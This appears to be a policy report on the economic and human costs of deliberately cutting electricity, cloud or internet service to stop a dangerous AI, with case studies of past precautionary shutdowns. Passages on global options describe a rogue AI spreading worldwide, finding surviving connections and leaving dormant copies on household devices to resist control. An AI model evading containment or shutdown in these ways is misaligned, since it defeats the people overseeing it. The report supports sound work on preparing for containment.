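Financial regulators now treat some cloud companies as essential to the financial system. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts and share it with regulators. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use these registers to judge how much harm a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can inspect each provider, make recommendations and impose daily fines if the provider refuses to cooperate.

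In Britain the Treasury makes the designation, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A designated provider must report serious incidents and test whether its services could survive severe failures. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any providers by January 2026, when a committee of MPs criticised the delay. By then the AWS failure in Northern Virginia had disrupted Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority.

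Neither system lets financial regulators switch off a data centre, or protects a designated provider from a shutdown order. As a last resort, EU countries' regulators can tell a bank to suspend its use of a critical provider, but the bank then needs somewhere else to run its systems. A government considering a broader cut could at least use the registers to identify many of the financial firms that would need help.

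### When the AI is the essential service

Even if a cut spared a bank's ordinary servers, the bank could have trouble working without AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them. Firms without such a system may not know which of their tasks would stop if a model were shut off.

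Governments also depend on AI. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024, and Jackson reports that the government is rapidly adding AI to administrative and defence systems. That count doesn't show which work could continue without AI. Losing a tool that drafts letters would be a nuisance, while losing one that sorts benefit claims could delay people's payments.

The US military's use of Claude shows that an organisation may take months to give up a model. In February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. The military was already using Claude on classified networks, where a replacement needs security approval and staff have to rebuild and test the tools that work with the model.

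The six-month deadline suggests that officials thought an immediate stop would do more harm than several more months of use, even though the defence secretary had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In an AI emergency, officials who relied on the dangerous model for their own work might hesitate to shut it down for the same reason. The deadline doesn't show how long the change needed to take.

Companies also find it hard to withdraw models from the public. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but users protested and it restored the model for paying customers within days. Newer models were available throughout, yet OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

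These delays concern permanent withdrawal. A short interruption is easier to bear. Haranas includes several Claude outages in August 2026 and a Gemini outage among the year's biggest cloud failures, but most customers could wait or switch to a competitor's model. They could not switch if a cut stopped every company's AI. If the cut lasted for weeks while officials searched for copies of a dangerous system, organisations would have to do the work by hand, perhaps with fewer staff than before they adopted AI.

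### How narrow could the cut be?

Officials could probably cut off the largest AI campuses without cutting off other sites. Epoch AI can find these campuses in satellite images by their cooling equipment, generators and substations. Most data centres have enough backup generators to run at full power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. Cutting their grid supply could stop much of the computing once any batteries ran down, though some sites, such as Abilene, also have gas turbines.

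Axios took the opposing view that AI cannot be shut off at any single point. This argument is strongest for a model that already has customers. A trained model is a set of files that companies can copy to any site with suitable chips, and the copies in shared cloud regions may use a small part of the total computing but still be enough to keep the model working. Officials would need cloud providers to switch off the right racks. If a provider refused, or nobody trusted its controls, officials might have to cut off whole cloud regions, along with the banks and hospitals that use them.

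The two views are therefore compatible. A narrow cut is a practical and fairly cheap way to stop a dangerous training run on a known campus, provided nobody has copied the model elsewhere. It works poorly against a widely used model, which would keep running on other campuses, and cutting enough regions to stop it could disrupt essential services in several countries.

Officials can't estimate the cost of a particular cut without better data. They would need to know who uses each building, how much of its electricity goes to AI chips and which essential services would fail if it were cut off. Epoch AI's computing estimates cover only AI chips, and Epoch notes that AI companies often keep their arrangements with cloud providers secret. The EU's registers cover only financial firms, and they record the country where a provider processes data, not the building.

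Governments could require data centres applying for a grid connection to identify which equipment they can switch off without stopping an essential service. Quebec's electricity company already asks whether customers will use their computers to mine cryptocurrency. It can also make miners reduce their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

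## Why would a national or global shutdown cost more than regional blackouts suggest?

The simplest way to estimate deaths in a national blackout is to multiply the death rate from a regional one by the country's population. Spain's 2025 blackout caused 3 or 4 excess deaths per million people, and New York City's in 2003 caused about 11. The United States has about 342 million people, so those rates give roughly 1,200 to 3,800 deaths for a one-day national blackout. The true uncertainty is wider, since the statistical interval for Spain alone gives 200 to 2,100. The rate from the Texas blackout, which happened during an extreme freeze, was 64 per million. That would give about 22,000 deaths, but a freeze that extreme wouldn't cover the whole country at once.

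A day without power in Texas would cost an estimated $10 billion to $30 billion. The same scaling gives about $110 billion to $330 billion for the United States.

The death estimates are probably too low for any shutdown longer than a day. In all three blackouts, places nearby still had electricity, and nearly everyone had power again within four days. A national shutdown would remove help from nearby areas and could last much longer.

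### Help from places that still have power

A blacked-out region normally gets fuel, food, repair crews and hospital beds from outside. Puerto Rico relied on this help after Hurricane Maria. In a national blackout, the refineries and pipelines that supply hospitals with diesel would stop too. Repair crews would matter less in a deliberate shutdown, because it would damage very little equipment.

Businesses also depend on suppliers elsewhere. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the direct loss of electricity accounts for 49% of the total cost of a transmission failure. The rest comes from effects on trading partners. These effects would be harder to offset if alternative suppliers had lost power too.

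But a national blackout needn't be very expensive if it is short. Chile lost power across nearly the whole country in February 2025, and Gonzales, Ito and Reguant estimate that the country lost $70 million of economic activity that day. The loss falls to $36 million after allowing for purchases and work that people made up later. Supermarket sales, for example, fell by 25% that day, but shoppers made up part of the drop afterwards.

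The estimate is low partly because it covers economic activity but not inconvenience, and partly because Chile lost little electricity. The figure of $2,170 per megawatt-hour implies a loss of about 32,000 MWh, compared with nearly a million in Texas in 2021. Shops and hospitals had hardly begun to use up their stocks when the power returned. Losing outside help probably matters much more once those stocks run low, so the extra cost of a national blackout should grow with its length.

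### Restarting without a live neighbour

Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with help from France and Morocco, which still had power. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the rest of the European grid disconnected automatically before the failure could spread. ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance beyond a small area of south-west France.

A newly restarted section of the grid is less likely to collapse when operators reconnect customers if it is linked to a large neighbouring grid that is still running, because that grid's thousands of generators can absorb the extra demand. Without that link, operators have to reconnect customers in smaller steps, and a failed step may force them to start again.

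Even with help from neighbouring grids, some black-start attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. A grid with no working neighbour would depend entirely on its own black-start stations.

The mainland United States has three main grids, in the east, the west and Texas. After a regional failure, operators can usually draw on the unaffected part of the same grid. If a government shut down all three grids, most of that support would disappear. Much of Canada belongs to the eastern and western grids, so Canadian operators would have to separate quickly to keep their own power. Quebec runs a separate grid with a lot of hydropower and could help restart the north-east, but it is far from Florida and California.

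A planned shutdown could be easier to recover from than an accidental blackout. Operators could shut power stations down in an orderly way and leave a few running to supply themselves and some essential lines. They could then rebuild the grid around these stations without a full black start. This would be load shedding on a huge scale, and it would work only if officials were willing to leave parts of the grid live.

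### Two weeks without power in northern Illinois

The most detailed model of a blackout lasting more than a day covers northern Illinois, where Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) supplies more than four million customers in and around Chicago. Ian Sue Wing of Boston University was the lead author of the 2025 study (USC Price School, *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages*). Berkeley Lab, which took part, puts the lost output at $1.8 billion for one day, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for fourteen.

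*Estimating the Economic Impacts of Widespread, Long-Duration Power Interruptions*, by Larsen, Baik and colleagues, puts customers' survey answers into a model of the regional economy. In spring 2022 the team asked households and businesses to imagine that every building within 20 miles suddenly lost power for a day, three days or two weeks. About half imagined a summer outage and half a winter one. The team aimed to survey 600 households, 200 small and medium businesses and 80 large ones. Few of the businesses they approached took part, so the answers may not be typical.

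The researchers used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which households supply labour and capital, firms buy from one another, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. It covers 38 industries in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They simulated an ordinary three months, then ran the model again with less electricity and with the extra costs and lost income that customers had described. The difference between the two results is the cost of the blackout.

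USC Price School attributes more than 70% of the two-week loss to steps people take to cope, such as renting generators or moving to hotels. This category seems to include other losses too, because the survey answers used in the model also covered spoiled food, lost wages and lost sales.

Berkeley Lab's summary gives the three losses as 1.3%, 2.6% and 10.4% of the area's output. These are shares of three months' output, which was $165.2 billion, and they don't match the dollar amounts beside them. They correspond to slightly larger losses, from the version of the model with existing levels of backup power. The dollar amounts appear to come from a version in which twice as many customers have backup power.

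| | 1 day | 3 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with existing backup power | $2.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Share of three months' output | 1.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Loss with twice as much backup power | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Share of three months' output | 1.1% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Average loss per day with existing backup power | $2.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

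The larger losses are the better guide to what would happen today. The two-week loss is only about 2.6% of a year's output, but it is two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion the area normally produces in two weeks.

The average cost per day falls by almost half as an outage lengthens from one day to fourteen, because the first day is the most expensive. Food spoils once, a factory loses the batch on its production line once, and restarting the machines costs about the same after a short outage as after a long one. Each day after the first adds about $1.1 billion, with no sign of a decline. The area normally produces $1.8 billion a day, so the model implies that more than a third of its economy would keep going without grid power.

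### Why the surrounding economy matters

Northern Illinois could keep so much of its economy going partly because the rest of the country would still have electricity. As in the national survey, most households planned to move somewhere with power during a long outage, and businesses said they would rent generators or transfer work to another site. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that there might not be enough generators to rent even in a regional blackout.

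Some places and industries in the model gain from a blackout. When only Cook County, which includes Chicago, loses power, some neighbouring counties do more business because they supply what Cook County can't. Restaurants, food shops and hotels earn more in long outages as people eat out and relocate. Even when all of ComEd's area is without power for two weeks, the rest of the three-state region loses only $0.6 billion. In a national blackout, the neighbouring counties would have no power either, so they couldn't make up for lost production.

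The difference between lost sales and lost output also suggests that outside supplies are important. Two weeks without power reduces firms' total sales by $8.5 billion but reduces output, after subtracting what firms buy from one another, by $17.1 billion. Output probably falls more because firms spend more on fuel, generators and temporary premises to keep selling. If they couldn't buy those things, sales would fall much further.

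Poorer households would struggle most. High-income households lose relatively more in a one-day outage, but low-income households lose more over two weeks, probably because they are less able to move away. If nobody could reach a place with power, money would offer less protection, although wealthier people would still be more likely to own a generator.

If the whole United States lost the same share of its output as northern Illinois does in the model, one day without power would cost about $95 billion and two weeks about $750 billion. The one-day figure is slightly below the range scaled up from Texas, which includes inconvenience to households. It is close to the $85 billion a day that Bor and colleagues estimate for combined freezing rain and wind that cut off power to 237 million Americans. They call this scenario an upper-bound stress test, and their measure of output includes sales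 between businesses, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The $750 billion figure is more likely to be too low, because it assumes that every region could still rely on its neighbours.

Puerto Rico gives some idea of what a blackout costs without neighbours who have power, because people can't drive off the island. For *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) surveyed customers there and estimated that a blackout of the whole territory would cost them at least $1 billion over one day, $5 billion over 14 days and $29 billion over 30. The average cost per day falls during the first two weeks, as in Illinois, so the fall can't depend entirely on having neighbours with power. But from day 15 to day 30 the cost is about $1.5 billion a day, more than on the first day.

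These amounts are hard to accept. Puerto Rico produces roughly $10 billion in 30 days, so a loss of $29 billion would be about three times its output in that time. Customers may have overestimated their losses, or the total may count the same goods more than once as they pass from firm to firm. Baik and colleagues still call it a lower bound, because it leaves out indirect losses, repairs and deaths. Even if the amounts are too high, the rise in the third and fourth weeks is plausible, since savings, generators and stocks of parts eventually give out. The Illinois model stops at two weeks, so it can't show whether the same would happen there.

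### What solar storms suggest about longer blackouts

Most estimates for blackouts lasting months concern solar storms. A large eruption on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through long power lines. These currents can collapse the grid's voltage, as they did in Quebec in 1989, when six million people lost power for about nine hours. They can also overheat the large transformers that connect power lines of different voltages. Operators can recover from a voltage collapse within hours, but a replacement transformer may take a year or more to arrive.

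Assumptions about transformer damage therefore explain much of the disagreement over cost. Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues (2018), in *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, compare earlier estimates, including these:

| Who loses power | For how long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between 8% and 66% of Americans | 24 hours | $7 billion to $42 billion |
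| 20 to 40 million people in North America | 16 days to 2 years | $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion |
| Parts of North America, Europe and East Asia | 5 months to a year | $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion worldwide |
| People across the United States | 4 to 10 years until full recovery | $1 trillion to $2 trillion |

An often-quoted estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's of London is for a blackout affecting 20 to 40 million people, but more recent work points to smaller blackouts. Bor and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that a once-in-a-century storm would cut power to 4.1 million Americans and cost $1.37 billion a day. They put the loss from a once-in-250-years storm at $2.07 billion a day. The total depends on how long it takes to replace the transformers.

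A deliberate cut should leave the transformers intact, so engineers could physically restore power in hours or days, as in Quebec in 1989, rather than over years as in the worst scenarios. Operators would at least know when a planned shutdown was coming, and warning can reduce the cost. Oughton and colleagues estimate that a severe storm could cost Britain £15.9 billion with no forecast but £2.9 billion with the forecasting available in 2018, because operators would have time to protect the grid.

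### Would society collapse?

In 2011 the German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, published a study of how a long blackout over a large area would affect transport, water, food, healthcare and other services. TAB concluded that it would be "nearly impossible to prevent a collapse of all of society". It based this judgement on how the services depend on one another, because there was little direct experience to draw on. *What happens during a blackout*, the published version of the study by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, notes that recent power cuts in Europe and North America had been local and had lasted a week at most.

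Some campaigners for a better-protected American grid go much further and say that up to 90% of the population could die within a year of losing power. Former leaders of a US congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses repeated this figure to Congress in 2017. They argue that cities hold only a few days' food, that clean water and sewage treatment need pumps, and that without modern industry the country could support only as many people as an old-fashioned rural economy, which is far fewer than live there now.

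Critics reply that no published calculation supports the 90% figure, and that it depends on there being almost no repairs, rationing, migration or foreign aid for a year. The food model by Moersdorf and colleagues doesn't support it either, since yields of the main crops in the model fall by less than half. The United States also turns much of its maize into animal feed and fuel, and people could eat some of that maize instead. Getting food to the cities would probably be harder than growing it.

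Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria is the closest real case to a national shutdown. BuzzFeed News estimated 961 excess deaths in the first six weeks, or about 290 per million people, and the official toll over nearly six months was 2,975. Many areas had no electricity throughout that time, though the storm itself caused some of the deaths. The same six-week rate in the United States would mean about 100,000 deaths, which would be a catastrophe but amounts to 0.03% of the population.

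The 90% claim therefore looks far too high, but Puerto Rico isn't a conclusive test because it had help from a country with working ports, refineries and hospitals. No modern society has gone a year without both electricity and outside help. Millions could die if water, medicine and food deliveries failed for months, but nobody can reliably estimate the number.

### A worldwide internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse

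Two of the three global options that Vermeer assessed for RAND would do severe harm. He considered them only for the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens people on a large scale. He calls his analysis preliminary.

Shutting down the internet worldwide would disrupt industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces. Vermeer expects massive economic damage unless countries had prepared, and harm to people's well-being that would depend on which services failed and for how long. He also doubts that a shutdown would work, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single point of control. The organisations that run it are spread over many countries, so no government could close it alone. A capable AI system might find connections that remained. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system,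 and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

Gruetzemacher notes that an incomplete shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, though he expects the system to keep spreading. Officials might therefore accept most of the damage of a global shutdown while only delaying the system.

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. Vermeer finds the effect on an AI system very uncertain, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can measure the real effect without setting off such a weapon. The power grid may be more vulnerable than the computers, so the pulse could cause a blackout but leave much of the AI hardware working.

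A pulse could also destroy the communications and computers people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer judges the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. He considers it better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region if officials know where the AI system is running. A power cut can also be reversed once the threat has gone, whereas a grid with burnt-out transformers would stay dark.

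### How long would a deliberate cut last?

Gruetzemacher recommends keeping a deliberate shutdown in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. How long that takes would depend on what went wrong. If AI systems had interacted by accident, engineers might only need to disable whatever connected them. But a system that resists control could leave dormant copies on household devices, so a lack of visible activity wouldn't prove that it was gone.

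Gruetzemacher's framework excludes methods of verification, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long verification would take. It could easily take longer than the ten hours of the Iberian blackout, because investigators would have to check many machines owned by different people in different countries. The shutdown would also slow them down, since they would need electricity to examine computers and working phones to report their findings.

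Officials could shorten the blackout by replacing it with a network cut. Gruetzemacher suggests disconnecting networks before restoring power, so that any surviving copies of the AI would stay isolated when their machines restarted. Computers could also restart in a restricted mode that allows only checks. In the most cautious version, networks would stay disconnected until people had replaced the equipment, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage had approached an existential scale. Officials would be strongly tempted to reconnect if the AI had shown no sign of activity.

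The costs in the Illinois model give officials a reason to delay restoring power. Scaled up to the whole country, they come to about $95 billion for the first day without power and about $50 billion for each later day. If officials restored power too early and had to cut it again, the country would bear most of the first-day cost twice, so one more day of checking could be cheaper than a second shutdown. But the same argument would apply again the next day, and the model leaves out the deaths that would accumulate as fuel, medicine and clean water ran out.

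## When have governments shut down essential systems as a precaution?

A precautionary shutdown stops a working system because of a suspected danger. Cutting power or networks to stop an AI system would often be precautionary. Governments have closed airspace, banks, shops and schools as a precaution, and electricity companies have switched off power lines. Internet shutdowns are more common, but governments usually order them to control information.

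### Aircraft in 2001 and 2010

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03, and officials did not know how many more aircraft had been hijacked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned all take-offs in the United States at 9:26, according to the trade magazine AIN (2007). At about 9:45 it ordered, for the first time, every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft were flying, and all of them landed safely.

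Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, gave the landing order without waiting for permission from headquarters. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator that day, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that the staff had the authority to do so and that they made smaller decisions to hold aircraft on the ground every day. Sliney said nobody had criticised him directly for it.

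Authority is less useful if the people who hold it don't know they have it. Sliney also described a more recent incident in which an unidentified aircraft approached New York and the military asked whether he was requesting intervention. He wasn't sure he had the authority, and by the time officials confirmed that he did, the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a photography flight.

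US airspace reopened to airlines after about two days, with new security checks. Aviation Strategy, which counts the closure as three days, puts the initial cost to airlines at $1 billion. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion within two weeks. That amount overstates the cost of the closure because, as Blair explains in *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines*, it also covered losses the airlines expected from lower demand until the end of the year.

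On 14 April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted explosively, and the British Met Office predicted that its ash would drift over northern Europe. National authorities started closing their airspace the next day, because the rules then required aircraft to avoid ash in any concentration. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. It had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet in 1982 and of a KLM one in 1989, though both crews restarted them and landed.

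Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in a week, affecting some 10 million passengers. The airline association IATA put its members' lost revenue at $1.7 billion, and the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated a worldwide loss of $4.7 billion. Airlines flew test flights, reported no damage and accused regulators of relying on a computer model. On 20 April, regulators and engine makers agreed that planes could fly in ash concentrations below 2 milligrams per cubic metre, and most flights resumed while ash was still in the air. A later laboratory study found the early ash unusually sharp and abrasive, which supports at least the first days of the closure.

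### Banks in 1933

On 6 March 1933, two days after becoming president, Franklin Roosevelt ordered every bank in the United States to close for four days, and he later extended the closure. Banks were already failing because depositors were withdrawing cash faster than banks could supply it. Michigan had closed its banks on 14 February, and most other states had closed or restricted theirs by the time Roosevelt acted.

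Roosevelt's legal authority to close the banks in March 1933 was doubtful, because he relied on a 1917 law about trading with enemies in wartime. Congress approved the closure retroactively on 9 March. Government examiners then decided which banks were sound enough to reopen, and the first did so on 13 March. While the banks were closed, people got by with cash, credit from shops and locally printed substitutes for money.

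There is no reliable estimate of the closure's cost. More than 2,000 banks never reopened, but many would have failed anyway. The public mostly blamed bankers. By the end of March, people had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded. The closure therefore probably helped the banks it stopped, whereas shutting down a working hospital or grid has no such benefit.

### Japan's reactors after 2011

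An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. On 6 May, prime minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant, citing a government estimate of an 87% chance of a major earthquake in that area within 30 years. He had no legal power to order a shutdown, but the company agreed three days later and the plant stopped within a week. Business leaders criticised him for asking without consulting them.

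The rest of Japan's reactors closed after the Fukushima accident without anyone ordering them to. The law already required each one to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local governors and the national government withheld approval to restart. The last working reactor stopped in May 2012. Officials therefore never had to make one large decision, and keeping each reactor off was easier than ordering it to stop. Restarting them was much harder. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, fewer than half have restarted.

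Power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal instead. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion (roughly $36 billion) in the 2013 financial year alone. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less in very cold weather. Those cities have 28% of the population, so the same rate would mean about 4,600 deaths nationally. Officially, radiation from the Fukushima accident has killed one person.

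The estimate can be disputed at each step. Electricity prices rose partly because of the nuclear shutdown, but also because fuel was expensive worldwide and the yen fell sharply after 2012. People also used less electricity because the government asked them to. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka studied those appeals and found even more deaths, but mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both studies support the idea that saving electricity can cause deaths, but their findings differ on when and why. Neither can show that the shutdown was a mistake, because nobody knows what accidents it prevented.

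### The lockdowns of 2020

On the evening of 23 March 2020, Britain's prime minister announced a lockdown and told people to stay at home. By then, hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed, and researchers at Imperial College London had projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody acted. Ministers made the lockdown law three days later, using a public health act from 1984. They promised a review after three weeks, but the first significant easing came after seven, and further lockdowns followed.

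British output fell by about a fifth between April and June compared with the previous three months. The lockdown caused only part of this fall, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. In the United States, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Some of the economic loss blamed on a shutdown can therefore come from the danger itself. Critics accused the British government both of acting too late and of doing too much, and a public inquiry concluded in 2025 that it had acted too late.

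### California's wildfire shutoffs

Power lines can start fires when strong winds break them or blow branches onto them. In 2018 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later, expecting to owe more than $30 billion for this and earlier fires. California courts can make an electricity company pay for a fire its equipment caused even if the company wasn't negligent.

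California regulators had already allowed electricity companies to switch off lines in dangerous weather, and in October 2019 PG&E did so on a large scale. On October 9, after forecasts of dry, windy weather, it started cutting power to more than 700,000 customers, or over two million people. It had given one or two days' notice, but its website crashed as people tried to find out whether they would lose power. Crews had to inspect the lines before switching them back on, so some areas were without power for several days.

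Michael Wara of Stanford University used Berkeley Lab's calculator to estimate the cost of that shutoff at between about $65 million, if all the customers were households, and about $2.5 billion, with businesses included. The upper figure is probably too high. If two million people lost power for two days on average, it comes to about $625 per person per day, roughly three times the daily cost per person of the 2021 Texas outage. The calculator's first version also estimated the cost of long outages poorly.

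A man in Pollock Pines who used an oxygen machine died within minutes of losing power. The autopsy attributed his death to heart disease, so it is unclear whether the outage contributed, as with many deaths in accidental blackouts.

PG&E later found more than 100 places where wind had damaged the lines it had switched off. Some of that damage would probably have started fires if the power had been on. During a second shutoff on 23 October, PG&E turned off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left on a high-voltage line that started the Kincade Fire. The governor blamed the shutoffs on the company's greed and mismanagement, and regulators later penalised it $106 million for handling them badly.

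### New Zealand's plan for solar storms

New Zealand's plan for solar storms is the closest match to cutting power because of an uncertain warning about AI. After a solar storm destroyed a transformer in Dunedin in November 2001, the grid company Transpower wrote a procedure for protecting its other transformers. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers and grid operators extended the procedure to the whole country in 2022. They tested each change in a model of the currents a storm would cause and a model of the grid's stability, and produced a list of 24 lines to disconnect. Disconnecting them breaks up long lines, which reduces the current that reaches the most vulnerable transformers, and the remaining lines can still supply everyone.

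Transpower first used the national plan in May 2024. It declared a grid emergency at about 21:00 UTC on 10 May and disconnected lines in the South Island in about ten minutes. Staff began disconnecting North Island lines 20 minutes after an alert that the geomagnetic storm had reached G5, the top of the five-point scale, and finished ten minutes later. No customer lost power. The current at one Dunedin transformer peaked at 99 amps, and Mac Manus and colleagues calculate that it would have reached 200 amps without the plan. All the lines were back in service by 13 May, according to Transpower (2024).

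Even so, the alert email arrived 49 minutes after the storm crossed the G5 threshold. The largest magnetic disturbance in the North Island came well before staff switched the lines there, although some of the strongest currents came later. The storm was also about a tenth as strong as the extreme one the researchers had modelled.

The plan for a severe solar storm is to cut off customers. Transpower's *Space weather and the power system* states that the company may switch off parts of the system because repairing or replacing damaged equipment could take much longer than the shutdown. Estimates of how long people would be without power vary: up to 36 hours (RNZ, 2024), up to three days (RNZ's *Simulated emergency response to solar storm exercise run for first time*, 2025), and about six days (a draft public alert quoted in RNZ's *Solar storms*, 2024).

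*Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) models a worst case in which all of New Zealand has no power for three days while a solar storm passes, then gets it back over the next three. It puts the loss at up to NZ$3.58 billion, which is 0.98% of the country's annual output, or about 60% of what it produces in six days. The model assumes that operators or automatic protection would disconnect transformers before the storm ruined them, so this is close to an estimate of what a deliberate national power cut would cost.

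Oughton and colleagues also calculate that switching plans like the one used in 2024 could save up to NZ$330 for every dollar spent. But they count only the engineers' time as spending, and the ratio appears to assume that an extreme storm happens. It doesn't include the cost of cutting off customers for a storm that turns out to be weak.

The *National Space Weather Response Plan* (2024), from New Zealand's emergency management agency, NEMA, has the grid operator Transpower lead the technical response, and a minister can declare a national emergency. Officials would have 12 to 36 hours to prepare after the Sun ejected a cloud of charged material, but satellites would measure its strength only 15 to 60 minutes before it arrived. If the measurement showed that the storm was weak, NEMA would stand the response down.

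New Zealand has rehearsed the plan but hasn't settled every legal question. RNZ found lawyers still discussing, during the agency's first exercise in November 2025, whether existing law gave the right agencies the power to shut systems down. In May 2026 the electricity industry practised telling power stations to shut down and local companies to disconnect customers, according to the Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2026* (2026). Some companies said they would rotate the cuts between areas and keep critical services supplied where possible.

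### The cases compared

| Shutdown | Time from warning to order | Authority beforehand | Length and ease of reversal | Estimated cost | Who was criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | 23 minutes from the second crash to the ban on take-offs | Yes, though never used nationally | 2 to 3 days; easy after security checks | $1 billion to airlines | Almost nobody, for the closure |
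| European airspace, 2010 | 1 day | Yes | 6 days; easy once regulators set an ash limit | $1.7 billion to airlines, $4.7 billion worldwide | Regulators and forecasters |
| US banks, 1933 | 3 weeks after Michigan's closure | Doubtful | A week for the first banks; needed inspections | Unknown | Bankers |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | 8 weeks to the Hamaoka request | None for Hamaoka; inspection rules for the rest | Years; very hard | ¥3.6 trillion in one year, disputed deaths | Nuclear companies, regulators and Kan |
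| British lockdown, 2020 | 7 weeks after the first confirmed cases | Partly | 7 weeks to the first significant easing; gradual | Output down by a fifth, partly for other reasons | The government |
| California, 9 October 2019 | 1 or 2 days after the forecast | Yes | Up to several days; needed line inspections | $65 million to $2.5 billion | PG&E |
| New Zealand, May 2024 | 20 minutes after the G5 alert | Yes | About 2 days; easy | Very little | Nobody |

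### What do they have in common?

In five of the seven cases, people had recently seen serious harm. In the other two, the volcanic ash and New Zealand's solar storm, the last serious damage had happened more than 20 years earlier, but experts had already written down what to do at a given level of danger. A rule agreed in advance may therefore make up for the lack of a recent disaster.

Clear authority seems to affect how quickly a shutdown happens more than whether it happens. The four cases with clear authority took between 20 minutes and two days. In the other three, leaders took weeks and then improvised, using a wartime law, a request, or an announcement made before the legal rules were ready. They could probably improvise because the public could already see the harm.

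Most of the shutdowns were also supposed to be short. Roosevelt first announced a four-day bank closure, and Britain's ministers promised to review the lockdown in three weeks. The expected length mattered more to the decisions to shut down than the actual length, since Britain's lockdown and Japan's shutdown both lasted far longer than people first expected.

Liability explains California's power shutoffs better than it explains the other cases. PG&E expected to pay far more for fires than in penalties for handling the shutoffs badly, and its customers bore most of the cost of being without power, so it had a strong incentive to shut off more power than necessary. Europe's aviation regulators had a similar incentive to ground flights, because the public would have blamed them for a crash, while airlines paid for the cancellations. Liability explains less about the 1933 bank holiday or the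 2001 order for planes to land.

In nearly every case, people had a substitute for the lost service. Travellers could drive or take a train, Japan could burn gas, and many people could work from home. New Zealand's remaining lines carried the power in 2024. Customers had the fewest alternatives in California's shutoff, the only one of the seven that cut off people's electricity. It caused some of the strongest complaints even though it lasted only days.

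### Would a cut aimed at AI meet these conditions?

A narrow power or network cut to stop a training run would meet some of these conditions. Customers could keep using existing models, and the company could restart the training later. The expected length of the cut would matter less because an idle data center campus costs much less than a regional blackout.

A broad cut to stop an AI system would meet very few of these conditions. Households have no good substitute for electricity, and officials couldn't say when it would return. New Zealand's operators can watch a storm weaken, and Californian crews can inspect a line, but there is no agreed test for whether every copy of an AI system is gone. Regulators ended the ash closure by agreeing on a numerical limit, and no similar limit exists for deciding when to start or end a cut over AI.

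Legal authority and liability rules also provide little support for either kind of cut. Colgan and colleagues concluded that American officials have no quick, lawful way to cut power to a rogue AI system. An electricity company that disconnected a data centre by mistake could expect claims from its customers, but it is unclear who would be liable for failing to disconnect a dangerous one. PG&E had the opposite incentive, because it risked greater liability by leaving the power on than by cutting it.

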